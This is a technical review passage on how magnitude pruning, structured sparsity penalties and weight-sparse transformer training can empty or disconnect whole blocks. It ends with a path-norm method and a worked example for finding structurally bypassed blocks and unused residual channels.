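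*Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* proposes a score, LAMP, that sets the density of each layer automatically. The score of a weight w is

w² / (the sum of the squares of w and all larger weights in its layer)

where "larger" refers to absolute values. The method then applies one threshold to the whole network. The largest weight in each layer always scores exactly 1, the highest possible value, so every layer keeps at least one weight.

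In the earlier example, one matrix has weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other has weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Their LAMP scores are 1, 0.44, 0.25 and 0.16 in the first matrix, and 1, 0.39, 0.18 and 0.07 in the second. Keeping the four weights with the highest scores leaves two in each matrix, whereas keeping the four largest weights would remove every weight from the second.

In tests on four families of image networks, LAMP gave better accuracy at a given sparsity than a global threshold, uniform pruning and two other rules. Vandersmissen and Oramas tested a closely related score, and their results suggest that at extreme sparsity it helps mainly by preventing collapse. In VGG-16 at 99.88% sparsity, the score raised average accuracy from 51.5% to 84.0%. In ResNet-20 at the same sparsity, accuracy was 43.7% with the score and 45.7% without it, a difference well within the variation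 between runs.

A transformer block can stop working even if every matrix keeps one weight, because the surviving weights in W_in and W_out may belong to different neurons. LAMP compares each weight only with others in the same matrix, so it cannot detect this mismatch.

### Removing blocks on purpose

Other researchers have used skip connections to remove whole blocks deliberately. This always shortens the computation, whereas removing scattered weights often saves little time on ordinary hardware.

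Wen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, added a penalty to the training loss for each convolutional layer:

loss + λ·Σ_l ‖W_l‖

where ‖W_l‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer l, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of ‖W_l‖ is W_l/‖W_l‖, which has length 1 however small the weights are. The penalty therefore pulls on a weak layer as hard as on a strong one and can drive it all the way to zero. Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, becomes weaker as the weights shrink.

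To keep the network connected, Wen and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-20, and only to the layers inside its blocks, leaving out the first layer and the skip convolutions. After training with the penalty, they deleted the layers whose weights were all zero and trained the rest further. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Layers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-20 | 20 | 8.82% |
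| After the penalty | 18 | 7.40% |
| After a stronger penalty | 14 | below 8.82% |
| Original ResNet-32, for comparison | 32 | 7.51% |

The 18-layer network was more accurate than the original, but probably not because it had fewer layers. A network that was trained with the penalty but kept all 20 layers had only slightly higher error than the one with 18. Both also started from the original network's trained weights, so they had more training than it did. The experiment shows that this ResNet could lose six layers without becoming less accurate.

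*Concurrent Training and Layer Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* instead gives each block a random switch:

h' = h + ξ·B(h)

At each training step, ξ is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise. The method learns π for each block along with the weights. The paper proves that, with the prior it places on the switches, every optimal solution has each π at exactly 0 or 1, so the final network is deterministic. It also derives conditions under which a block whose weights and π are both shrinking will continue towards zero, which lets the method delete the block during training without losing one that might have recovered. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the method reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of two to three with a minor loss of accuracy.

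Lin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Redundant Mappings in Transformer Models via Spectral-Normalized Identity Prior*, brought the idea to transformers. They pruned BERT, a language model from Google with 12 transformer layers, which together contain 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Their method looks at the output vector v of each head and each MLP block and applies a threshold ε:

- If every entry of v is smaller than ε in absolute value, the model replaces v with zero.
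- Otherwise, it leaves v unchanged.

Each round of pruning sets one threshold ε for heads and another for MLP blocks, each equal to the smallest average output among the remaining components of that kind. The model then trains with these thresholds in place. Next, the method counts how often each head or MLP block had its output replaced with zero, removes those zeroed often enough, and trains the smaller model again.

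At first, no threshold worked well. The outputs of the attention heads were all of similar size, while those of the MLP blocks varied widely between layers. Lin and colleagues therefore divided each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, which limits how much the matrix can stretch a vector. This made it easier to separate important from unimportant parts. On five language tasks, BERT scored as follows after losing 50% and 75% of the parameters in its attention and MLP blocks:

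| Task | Full model | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.7 | 91.8 | 88.4 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.6 | 88.9 | 87.8 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 90.9 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 91.6 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 84.7 | 82.8 | 78.3 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for MRPC, where they are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

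On most tasks, removing MLP blocks did more damage than removing attention heads. The method tended to remove MLP blocks near the beginning and end of the model, but attention pruning showed no such pattern. The heads it removed differed somewhat between tasks. On the sentiment task, removing individual heads worked much better than removing whole attention blocks, and pruning attention and MLP blocks separately worked much better than removing whole transformer layers. Many of BERT's layers therefore seem to contain both useful and dispensable parts.

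The method prunes by output size, which doesn't measure how much information an output carries. A constant block with a large bias would exceed the threshold and stay in the model, although it is structurally bypassed. The method can also remove a head whose output is small but useful. Lin and colleagues note that accuracy drops significantly without retraining, so at least some of the removed parts were contributing to the predictions, and the remaining parts had to compensate.

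### What accuracy can hide

Tanaka and colleagues treat sharp drops in accuracy as a sign of layer collapse. This is a reasonable test for VGG networks, but averaging over runs can hide a collapse. In one experiment by Vandersmissen and Oramas, VGG-16 at 89% sparsity had an average accuracy of 65.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.6 points. Two runs at 92.5% and one at 10% would give these figures, so most likely one network had collapsed and the other two were almost unharmed.

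The test is less reliable for residual networks. Magnitude pruning reduced accuracy to chance in Tanaka and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments but not when Frankle and colleagues repeated them, possibly because of small differences in initialisation or training settings.

Two networks can have similar accuracy but use their layers differently. Frankle and colleagues found that, in ResNet-20 at 73.8% sparsity, SynFlow kept more than 70% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP kept less than 40%. Yet the accuracies of all the methods they applied before training were within one percentage point of each other.

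Empty blocks could be even harder to detect from accuracy in transformers, because pruning never removes their identity skip connections. Two 16-block transformers with the same number of nonzero weights could have the same accuracy even if one has its weights spread over all the blocks and the other has eight empty blocks. If the results of de Jorge and colleagues carry over from images to text, the one with empty blocks might even be the better model. Telling them apart requires examining the weights block by block.

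## What weight-sparse training does to whole blocks

Gao and colleagues make a transformer sparse during training and give every weight matrix the same density. This rules out emptying one of a block's matrices, the simplest way to disable the block. A block can still stop contributing if its remaining weights do not connect to each other or are too small to matter.

### The training recipe

Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. With the usual proportions of GPT-2, the OpenAI language model whose design they follow, each MLP block has 8,192 neurons. Each attention block has 128 heads with 16 channels each. Gao and colleagues train them on Python code, and every training step has three parts:

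1. Calculate the gradient for every weight, including those that are currently zero, and scale the gradient down if its root mean square exceeds 1.
2. Update all the weights with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that also applies weight decay.
3. Apply magnitude masking to each matrix, keeping the same fraction of the weights in every one.

Training starts with dense matrices. The number of nonzero weights then falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains.

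When density falls linearly, most of the relative change comes at the very end of the decline. With a final density of 1 in 1,000, a neuron in a model of width 2,048 has about 1,000 nonzero input weights a quarter of the way through training, about 43 at 49%, and two when the decline ends at 50%. The learning rate includes a factor of 1/√L0 because sparser models need larger steps. This factor grows about 32-fold from the dense start, mostly near the end of the decline. Gao and colleagues found that the gradual decline brought no benefit without this factor. They also tried schedules that reach the target density within the first few steps and got similar final losses, so the slow decline may not be essential.

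A bug put the biases, embedding and unembedding on a different schedule, so they became sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. Fixing it made the models very slightly worse, so the bug was left in place.

The models also have mild activation sparsity. At each point inside a block, only the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values pass through, and the rest become zero.

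### How a removed weight returns

For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of its gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction in the first steps, one update moves a weight from zero to

w = −η·m/(√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε a small constant. Because the masking resets a weight that is still too small, small steps cannot add up in the weight itself. They can add up only in m, which mainly reflects the last ten or so steps. This is one reason to keep both averages for all weights, including the removed ones. When Gao and colleagues tried to keep them only for the most important entries, training suffered noticeably.

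They also set ε to 0.1, while a common default is 0.00000001. With a tiny ε, any steady gradient moves a weight by about η, however small the gradient. With ε at 0.1, a steady gradient of 0.1 moves it by half of η, and a steady gradient of 0.01 moves it by only an eleventh of η. A removed weight can therefore return only if its gradient is fairly large and steady, and if the smallest surviving weight in its matrix is no larger than about η. Returns should become rarer as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Gao and colleagues believe their method does not explore the possible sets of weights as efficiently as it could.

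The limit on activations makes it harder for a neuron that has lost its inputs to recover. A neuron with no input weights or bias has an activation of exactly zero, so it normally falls outside the top quarter. No gradient then reaches its input weights, even if its output weights are intact.

### Equal budgets for every matrix

At width 2,048 and a density of 1 in 1,000, W_in and W_out each keep about 16,800 of their 16.8 million entries, and the four attention matrices each keep about 4,200 of their 4.2 million. No matrix can become empty, so layer collapse as Tanaka and colleagues define it cannot happen.

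There is one possible exception. GPT-2's original code stores a block's query, key and value weights in a single array. If the training code does the same and applies one budget to that array, the budget guarantees only that the three matrices together are not empty. In principle, all the nonzero weights could be in W_Q and W_K, leaving none in W_V. The budget also covers all 128 heads at once, so although a head has about 33 nonzero weights in each matrix on average, it could have none.

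A single threshold for the whole model would protect blocks much less. Suppose that the weights in every matrix follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, except in one MLP block, where it is half as large. Keeping 1 weight in 1,000 requires a threshold of about 3.3 standard deviations. This is about 6.6 standard deviations for the weaker block, and only about 1 in 20 billion of its weights would exceed it. The block has 34 million weights, so it would almost certainly lose all of them. At a density of one half, the same block would keep about 18% of its weights. Trained weights tend to have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would reduce this effect.

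The initial weights could make blocks more likely to be bypassed. GPT-2's initialisation scales down the output matrix of each block by the square root of the number of blocks, which is a factor of four in a 16-block model. A global threshold that kept only the largest 1 in 1,000 weights at initialisation would empty W_O and W_out in every block, bypassing them all.

Equal budgets fix the number of nonzero weights in each matrix, but not their magnitude. A block can have its full share of weights and still add almost nothing to the residual stream if those weights are all tiny, for example below a millionth.

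Such weak blocks are common in deep dense models. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced each layer of a pre-norm transformer with its best linear approximation. By this measure, 14 layers contributed little in a 32-layer model, compared with three in a 16-layer model. They attribute this to the residual stream growing with depth until any one block's output is small by comparison. Models trained with stronger weight decay, which pushes more weights close to zero, had slower growth and used their later layers better. This is mildly encouraging for sparse models, but the result may not carry over because weight decay does not set weights to exactly zero or give each matrix a budget. Most of Gao and colleagues' models should also suffer less from this problem because they have only eight layers.

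### Disconnection by chance

Even with equal budgets, a block's nonzero input and output weights can belong to different neurons. One way to judge the risk of this mismatch is to assume the nonzero weights fall in random positions.

At width 2,048 and a density of 1 in 1,000, a neuron has 2,048 possible input weights, about two of which are nonzero on average. The probability that it has none is

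0.999^2048 ≈ 0.129

The probability that it has no output weights is the same. The probability that it lacks one or the other, or both, is

1 − (1 − 0.129)² ≈ 0.241

These numbers depend heavily on the density:

| Density | Average inputs per neuron | Neurons without inputs | Neurons without inputs or without outputs | Expected number in a block of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20.5 | about 1 in a billion | about 2 in a billion | 0 |
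| 1 in 500 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 270 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 12.9% | 24.1% | 1,980 |

Disconnected neurons are therefore a problem only at extreme sparsity. In the model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, about 1 in 100 weights is nonzero. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies the same kind of masking to an eight-layer model of width 2,048, trained to predict steps in formal proofs. The highest sparsity it uses is 90%, which leaves each neuron with about 205 inputs.

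Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights moves it towards the bottom of the table. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so each neuron has half as many nonzero weights on average. Gao and colleagues recommend scaling this way because it improves both capability and interpretability.

Even if only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, random placement would almost never disconnect a whole MLP block, because all 8,192 neurons would have to lack an input or an output. Each neuron has a 0.241 probability of this, so the probability for all of them is 0.241^8,192, which is less than 10^-5,000. A single attention head is more likely to be disconnected because only its 16 value channels carry information. The probability that all 16 are disconnected is about 1 in 8 billion for each of the model's 1,024 heads.

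Training does not place weights at random. The useful neurons may end up with many weights and others with none, so many more neurons could be disconnected than in the table. That alone would not disconnect the block, because the weights would be concentrated in neurons with both inputs and outputs.

If input and output weights ended up on different neurons, training would tend to correct this. An output weight gets no gradient if its neuron is never active, so only weight decay acts on it. The weight halves in about 700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and the paper's weight decay of 0.1. As these weights shrink, the output weights of active neurons can re-enter the matrix more easily. The block should then reconnect, unless the learning rate has already fallen too far. A bypass that lasts until the end of training is more likely to be functional, meaning that the block's connections are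 intact but its output is negligible.

### The floor of four weights

To reduce the number of dead neurons, Gao and colleagues added a rule that the masking does not remove a weight if this would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights. The rule made the loss worse and had no clear effect on interpretability, and they are not sure they would use it again. They also suspect it keeps alive some irrelevant neurons that would otherwise die, which could make randomly chosen neurons look harder to interpret.

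At width 2,048, this floor of four input weights per neuron already amounts to a density of 1 in 512, but a model with a density of 1 in 1,000 has only about two per neuron on average. Gao and colleagues do not explain how they reconcile the floor with the sparsest budgets. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the published code and models, does not explain it either, and its reference for the exact training hyperparameters is still marked "[todo]".

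The floor may count input and output weights together. The 8,192 neurons of an MLP block would then need 32,768 of the 33,554 weights in its two matrices. Fewer than 800 would remain to be assigned by size, so almost every neuron would have exactly four weights. Alternatively, the sparsest models may be wider. At width 4,096, a density of 1 in 1,000 gives each neuron 4.1 inputs and 4.1 outputs, just enough for a floor of four in each matrix. The floor might also be relaxed when the budget is too small.

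If each neuron in an MLP block must keep at least four nonzero weights in each matrix, every neuron has both inputs and outputs, so the block cannot be disconnected internally. If the minimum applies only to the neuron's total across both matrices, a neuron can have four inputs and no outputs, and the block is disconnected if every neuron lacks either inputs or outputs.

Under either rule, the floor would determine where nearly all the weights go in the sparsest models. An even spread of weights over a block's neurons would then be weak evidence that the block is useful. The floor also doesn't prevent neurons from becoming inactive, because their four weights can be tiny or come from channels that are rarely active. Gao and colleagues report that training still produces many dead neurons, and they hope that better ways to reinitialise these neurons will help.

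### Penalties instead of budgets

A different approach is to let training decide how many weights to keep, by adding a cost for each nonzero weight to the loss. The number of nonzero weights has no useful gradient, because it changes only in jumps. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2018) therefore multiply each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1. They draw the gate from a distribution called HardConcrete, under which it is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts the weights and the gate probabilities together to minimise

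loss + λ·Σ_i P(gate i is not zero)

where λ is the cost per weight.

Gao and colleagues tried this on a small language-modelling task. At high values of λ, the model often switched off all its weights and could learn nothing further. They solved this by setting a minimum value for the penalty, called a sparsity floor, so that once the expected number of nonzero weights is low enough, removing more no longer reduces the penalty. They also changed the initial values so that a fixed share of the weights started at zero. Even with these changes, the loss at every level of sparsity was slightly higher than with masking.

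Skip connections make it easier for such a penalty to remove a block. Switching off a block with n active weights lowers the penalty by about λ·n and raises the loss only by what the block contributed. With λ at one millionth and 33,554 active weights in an MLP block, the penalty falls by 0.034, so removing the block is a net gain if it improves the loss by less than that. In a network without skip connections, removing a layer would raise the loss by far more. The sparsity floor doesn't change this calculation for single blocks, because a model can reach the required total with all its active weights in a few blocks.

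Some evidence from simpler networks suggests that it helps to treat layers separately. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) divides a fully connected network into two-layer pieces and penalises one piece after another. It fixes the scale of the inner weights in each piece and applies the penalty to the outer ones, so that whole neurons disappear. This led to fewer collapses than penalising all layers at once, and it worked over a wider range of penalty strengths. The collapse rate was still lower when both methods had the same amount of compute.

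Giving each matrix an equal budget avoids the problem more directly, because weights in different blocks never compete. However, a block then gets its full share of weights even if the model has no use for that block. The ResNets of de Jorge and colleagues worked better with more weights in a few deep layers and none in some others, which equal budgets don't allow.

### The bigram table

The dense table in Gao and colleagues' models, here called T, has a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. The model adds the row of the most recent token to the scores for the next token:

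scores = W_U·N(h) + T[last token]

where h is the residual stream after the last block and W_U is the unembedding. The table can store how often each token follows each other token, known as bigram frequencies. Without it, the sparse weights would have to memorise these frequencies. The table improves the loss and is easy to interpret, so Gao and colleagues saw little harm in leaving it dense.

The 16 blocks of a model of width 2,048 have about 403 million weights, of which about 403,000 are nonzero at a density of 1 in 1,000. The table has 4.2 million nonzero entries, which is about 1% of the total number of weights in the blocks but about ten times the number of nonzero weights.

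Because the table skips every block, a model whose 16 blocks had all stopped working would still predict the next token about as well as bigram frequencies allow. That is far better than guessing uniformly among 2,048 tokens, which gives a cross-entropy of 7.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). To find out whether a model's blocks contribute anything, one should compare its loss with that of the table alone.

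The sparse embedding creates a similar problem at the input. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a token has about two nonzero channels on average, and random placement would leave about 260 of the 2,048 tokens with none. Most of the models have no positional embeddings, so the blocks could not tell these tokens apart. The table would still distinguish them, but only when they are the most recent token. Training probably leaves the common tokens with at least one nonzero channel, since losing them would hurt the model's predictions.

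### Dead neurons in activation-sparse models

A neuron can also be dead even if all its weights are nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models with dense weights and very sparse activations on short children's stories. The models have five layers and 256 residual channels. For each token, every MLP block keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each block has 256 × M neurons, where M is a width factor.

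They counted a neuron as dead if it was active on fewer than one in a million tokens of validation text. The share of dead neurons rose with width and with activation sparsity:

| Neurons per block | Active per token (K) | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 (M = 32) | 8 | 3.5% |
| 16,384 (M = 64) | 16 | 15.7% |
| 16,384 (M = 64) | 8 | 22.9% |

This happened even though Korznikov and colleagues tried to prevent it by giving new random weights, every 1,000 steps, to any neuron that was active on fewer than five in a million tokens. For further work they chose the model in the first row, the sparsest one with an acceptable share of dead neurons.

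A penalty on activations can leave even more neurons dead. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), a neuron counts as dead if it stays inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of neurons were dead, and stronger penalties raised that share. The number of dead neurons stabilized after only about 1,000 steps.

These percentages are a poor guide to weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues let a quarter of the activations through (2,048 of 8,192 neurons), while Korznikov and colleagues allow 8 of 16,384 in their most extreme setting. Dead neurons in the weight-sparse models are therefore less likely to result from competition for active places and more likely to result from missing or very small weights.

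The two designs have a similar safeguard against inactive blocks. Because Korznikov and colleagues select K neurons in each MLP block separately, every block stays active as long as some of its neurons have positive inputs. The fraction of dead neurons can reach 23% without any block becoming inactive. But neither a fixed number of active neurons nor a fixed number of nonzero weights shows that a block's output is useful.

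### What is known about the released models

OpenAI has published the weights of all the models in Gao and colleagues' paper, so anyone can count the nonzero weights and dead neurons in each block, but no one seems to have published such a count. The code guide lists the models by name and overall size. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, which describes a separately released copy of one model, gives only the total number of parameters. The website Neuronpedia lets visitors browse the neurons of a model by Gao and colleagues by layer, but does not summarise them by block.

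Results for one model may not hold for the others. OpenAI notes that the 118-million-parameter model behind the paper's string-closing circuit is older. Its training method differed somewhat from the published one and covered several values of L0 at once.

The published circuits give some indirect evidence about a newer model with 475 million parameters. Its circuits for counting brackets and tracking variables run through the attention blocks of layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the MLP block of layer 7, counting from zero, so at least these five of its 16 blocks carry information about the input. For a sparse model from the same paper, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that removing a single weight in the MLP block of layer 6 changes the cross-entropy by about 0.0004 nats, mainly at the words "import" and "from". They sampled weights from all the MLP blocks but did not report the results separately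 for each block.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), which replicates the recipe on children's stories, comes closest to reporting a constant block. It describes a circuit in which the layer 1 MLP outputs receive nothing from the rest of the circuit and are therefore constant. But Drori had pruned the model for a single task, and the same block may well respond to its input in the full model.

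## Finding disconnected blocks and channels from the weights

A test for structural bypass doesn't require running the model on text, but it must trace how the weights connect instead of just counting them.

### Direct and effective sparsity

*Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) distinguishes direct sparsity from effective sparsity. Direct sparsity is the fraction of weights that pruning has removed. Effective sparsity also counts the remaining weights that have lost their connection to the network's input or output. Formally, a weight is inactive if changing its value does not change the network's output for any input.

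In their example, pruning removes 11 of the 21 weights in a fully connected network, so the direct sparsity is 52%. But five of the ten remaining weights belong to neurons that no longer connect the input to the output. Counting those as inactive too brings the total to 16, which raises the effective sparsity to 76% and doubles the compression ratio from 2.1 to 4.2.

The gap can be much larger in real networks. LeNet-300-100 classifies handwritten digits and has two hidden layers, with 300 and 100 neurons. When Vysogorets and Kempe removed 99% of its weights at random, the direct compression ratio was 100, but the effective one was about 1,000. The last layer accounts for much of this. Random pruning leaves about ten of its 1,000 weights, so only about ten of the 100 neurons before it still connect to an output. The weights into the other 90 can no longer affect the output, and as a result,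 neither can most of the weights in the first layer. By this reasoning, only about 270 of the original 266,200 weights stay active.

Dead ends spread less in a transformer. A neuron without output weights makes its own input weights useless, but other parts of the model usually read the same channels, so the dead end doesn't spread beyond the block.

Extreme width could still disconnect a block. *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning* (2024) proves that as a plain network with at least four layers grows ever wider with a fixed number of remaining weights, random pruning almost certainly breaks every path. Gao and colleagues also widen their models at a fixed L0, but their models are far from this limit. With about 16,800 weights in each matrix, an MLP block would need hundreds of millions of neurons before random placement was likely to disconnect it.

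The ResNet-50 result is the most relevant to skip connections. At a direct sparsity just above 99%, magnitude pruning left only about 1 in 10,000 of the original weights active, instead of nearly 1 in 100. The same method disconnected most of the other networks very early, and Vysogorets and Kempe suggest that residual connections allowed ResNet-50 to be pruned further before this happened. The gap between remaining and active weights is probably so large because one empty convolution disconnects all the other convolutions in its block.

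The gap also depends on the pruning method. LAMP always keeps at least one weight in every layer, yet the effective compression of its networks reached ten times their direct compression on every architecture tested. At that point, at least nine in ten of the remaining weights were inactive. SynFlow showed practically no gap, because it gives inactive weights a score of zero and removes them in the next round. On LeNet-300-100, SynFlow was far more accurate than SNIP and GraSP at equal direct compression, but less accurate than both at equal effective compression.

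### The path-norm test

To calculate effective sparsity, Vysogorets and Kempe reuse the score that Tanaka and colleagues designed for SynFlow. For a plain network, the procedure is:

1. Linearise the network by removing its activation functions, and leave out the biases.
2. Calculate R as SynFlow does, from the absolute values of the weights and an input of ones.
3. Backpropagate to find the gradient of R with respect to each weight.
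4. Multiply each gradient by its weight. A remaining weight that scores zero is inactive.

With L weight matrices, the total is

R = 1ᵀ·|W_L|·…·|W_1|·1

where 1 is a vector of ones. The score of the weight from neuron j to neuron i is a product of three factors:

(paths from i to the outputs) × |w_ij| × (paths from the inputs to j)

Each path contributes the product of its weights. The score is zero if no path from the input reaches j, or if no path from i reaches the output.

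Frankle and colleagues used a simpler version. They set every remaining weight to 1 and every removed weight to 0, and fed in ones, so that R counted the paths. They treated any remaining weight with a gradient of zero as disconnected. They used this to test whether randomly rearranging the weights in each layer preserved accuracy only because it reconnected some of them. It did not, since even at 98.2% sparsity the rearrangement increased the number of active weights by at most 3.5%.

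Those were convolutional networks, in which several weights usually connect each pair of channels. Vysogorets and Kempe point out that this makes convolutional layers harder to disconnect than fully connected ones. A transformer's matrices are more like those of LeNet-300-100, with a single weight for each connection.

Deep networks can cause numerical problems. Frankle and colleagues needed double precision to compute SynFlow's scores on ImageNet networks deeper than ResNet-18, because the activations became too large. Very small products would be a bigger problem for this test, since one that rounds to zero would make a connected weight look disconnected. Setting the remaining weights to 1 avoids that error.

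### Adapting the test to transformers

In a network without skip connections, R itself is informative, because it drops to zero when pruning breaks the last path. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, often encountered such breaks in AlexNet, an image-recognition network without skip connections. They had first trained it further with a penalty that favours sparse weights. For each filter they studied, they kept only the kernels that mattered most for its activations. A kernel is the small grid of weights that connects one channel to another. The fewer kernels they kept, the more often the circuit lost every path from the image to the filter:

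| Kernels kept | Circuits with no path left |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 0.5% | 29.8% |
| 0.1% | 80.7% |

Hamblin and colleagues gave disconnected circuits a score of zero for how well they preserved the filter's activations. They also removed dead ends from the circuits that stayed connected, which made them sparser without changing what they computed.

In a transformer, the skip path keeps R above zero even if every block is empty. The test must therefore examine each block separately and use only the paths through its own weights. For an MLP block, the total is

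R_B = Σ_k (Σ_i |W_in[k,i]|)·(Σ_o |W_out[o,k]|)

where k runs over the neurons, i over the channels they read and o over the channels they write. R_B is zero exactly when no neuron has both an input weight and an output weight. Calculating it requires only the row sums of one matrix and the column sums of the other.

A block with positive R_B can still be structurally bypassed, because it might read only channels that are always zero or write only channels that nothing reads. A second pass, from the embedding to the unembedding, finds these cases. R is positive anyway in this pass, so the useful result is the score of each weight.

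Biases carry no information about the input, so the first run should leave them out. A second run can include each bias as a weight from an extra input that is always 1. If a block's total is zero in the first run and positive in the second, it is a constant block. Hamblin and colleagues faced a similar problem with filters that had lost all their kernels but still had a bias. Removing those biases made a difference only when less than 10% of the kernels remained, and the effect was usually small and sometimes improved the circuit.

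For RMSNorm, one can multiply the scaling factors into the weights that follow and ignore the division by the root mean square, because that division never turns a nonzero entry into zero. LayerNorm is less convenient because subtracting the mean makes every entry depend on every channel.

In an attention head, W_V and W_O form the same kind of pair as W_in and W_out, with value channels in place of neurons. But if the test treats the attention shares as constants, W_Q and W_K get scores of zero, and a channel read only by queries or keys seems to have no reader. In the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues, the later head reads the nesting depth from channel 1249 through a query. If nothing else read that channel, the test would wrongly mark the head that calculates the depth as a dead end.

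One solution is to replace the share A_ij with

1 + q_i·k_j

and to calculate the query q_i and the key k_j from absolute weights. The 1 represents the plain average that a head without queries still computes. The product is positive only if some query channel has weights in both W_Q and W_K.

Query biases should stay in q_i even in the first run, because a constant query still makes the scores depend on the keys. The string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues, for example, uses a constant query at the last token. A key bias adds the same amount to all of a query token's scores, so the softmax cancels it unless the head has an attention sink.

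### A worked example

Consider a stream with four channels. The embedding writes channels 1 and 2, the unembedding reads channels 1, 2 and 3, and all these weights are 1. Between them are two MLP blocks, A and B, each with two neurons and no biases. The blocks have 32 possible weights, six of which are nonzero:

| Edge | Weight | Score within its block | Score in the whole model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
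| Channel 2 to neuron A1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | on a complete path |
| Neuron A1 to channel 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | on a complete path |
| Channel 1 to neuron A2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | leads only to channel 4, which has no reader |
| Neuron A2 to channel 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | leads only to channel 4, which has no reader |
| Channel 1 to neuron B1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | B1 has no output weights |
| Neuron B2 to channel 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | B2 has no input weights |

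The total for block A is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. For block B it is 4 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0. Block B therefore has a structural bypass, although each of its matrices contains a nonzero weight. Moving the output weight from B2 to B1 would reconnect it.

The problem is not visible in R, the total for the whole model. The stream starts as (1, 1, 0, 0), block A changes it to (3, 1, 0, 3), and block B leaves it unchanged. The unembedding sums the first three channels, which gives R = 4. R would still be 2 if both blocks were empty.

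Direct sparsity in the two blocks is 26/32, or 81%. Only two weights lie on complete paths, so effective sparsity by the path-norm test is 30/32, or 94%.

### Classifying residual channels

The same example shows what can happen to single channels. The classification should leave out weights that score zero within their own block, since otherwise channel 3 would seem to have a writer and block B would seem to read channel 1. The result is:

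| Channel | Writers | Readers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | embedding, block A | block A, unembedding | bypasses block B only |
| 2 | embedding | block A, unembedding | unchanged from embedding to output |
| 3 | none | unembedding | never written |
| 4 | block A | none | written but never read |

Channel 3 is zero for every token. Deleting it and the weights that read it doesn't change the predictions, as long as RMSNorm still divides by the original number of channels. If a block had an output bias for this channel, the channel would be a constant instead of zero, and deleting it could change the predictions.

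Channels normally bypass some of the blocks. In the string-closing circuit, the MLP block of layer 0 writes the information about the opening quote, and the attention block of layer 10 reads it. The 18 blocks in between are not part of the circuit, though they may use the same channels for other purposes in the full model.

A channel that no block reads would be more surprising. At width 2,048 and a density of 1 in 1,000, each channel has an average of about eight input weights in each MLP block, so random placement would almost never leave a channel unread by every block. Finding several such channels would suggest that they resulted from training rather than chance.

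*Structured Pruning of Neural Networks with Budget-Aware Regularization* (Lemaire, Achkar and Jodoin, 2018) describes similar patterns in ResNets. Its method prunes individual output channels from blocks during training, under a limit on the total number of activations. If a block loses one output channel, the skip connection carries that channel past the block unchanged, while the block still adds to the others. A block can also write to a channel that was empty until then. A block that loses all its output channels disappears.

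A network pruned to a sixteenth of its original activations classified 91.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90.9% for the unpruned network. The comparison slightly favours the pruned network because it also learned from the unpruned network's outputs.

Standard code does not take advantage of this kind of bypass. It adds the block's output to the stream as an array of the same size, so it still computes the pruned channels, as zeros. Lemaire and colleagues wrote a special block that computes only the remaining channels. Without it, the reduction in activations was 12% to 58% smaller, depending on the dataset and the amount of pruning.

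Pruning could still disconnect these ResNets by emptying a skip convolution along with the rest of its block. Lemaire and colleagues called this "fatal pruning" and prevented it by always keeping at least one channel in the skip convolution.

### Unread channels and RMSNorm

Nothing reads channel 4 in the example, but it can still affect the output because RMSNorm divides every channel by the root mean square of all of them. Suppose the stream before the unembedding is (6, 8, 0, 0). The root mean square is 5, so the unembedding receives 1.2 and 1.6 from the first two channels. If block A adds 17.3 to channel 4, the root mean square rises to about 10 and these values fall to 0.6 and 0.8. This halves all the next-token scores, which leaves their ranking unchanged but makes the prediction less confident.

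In general, an unread channel with value u multiplies what every reader receives by

√(S/(S + u²))

where S is the sum of the squares of the other channels. In a stream with 2,048 channels, an unread channel of typical size changes the others by only about 0.02%. It must be far larger than the rest to matter.

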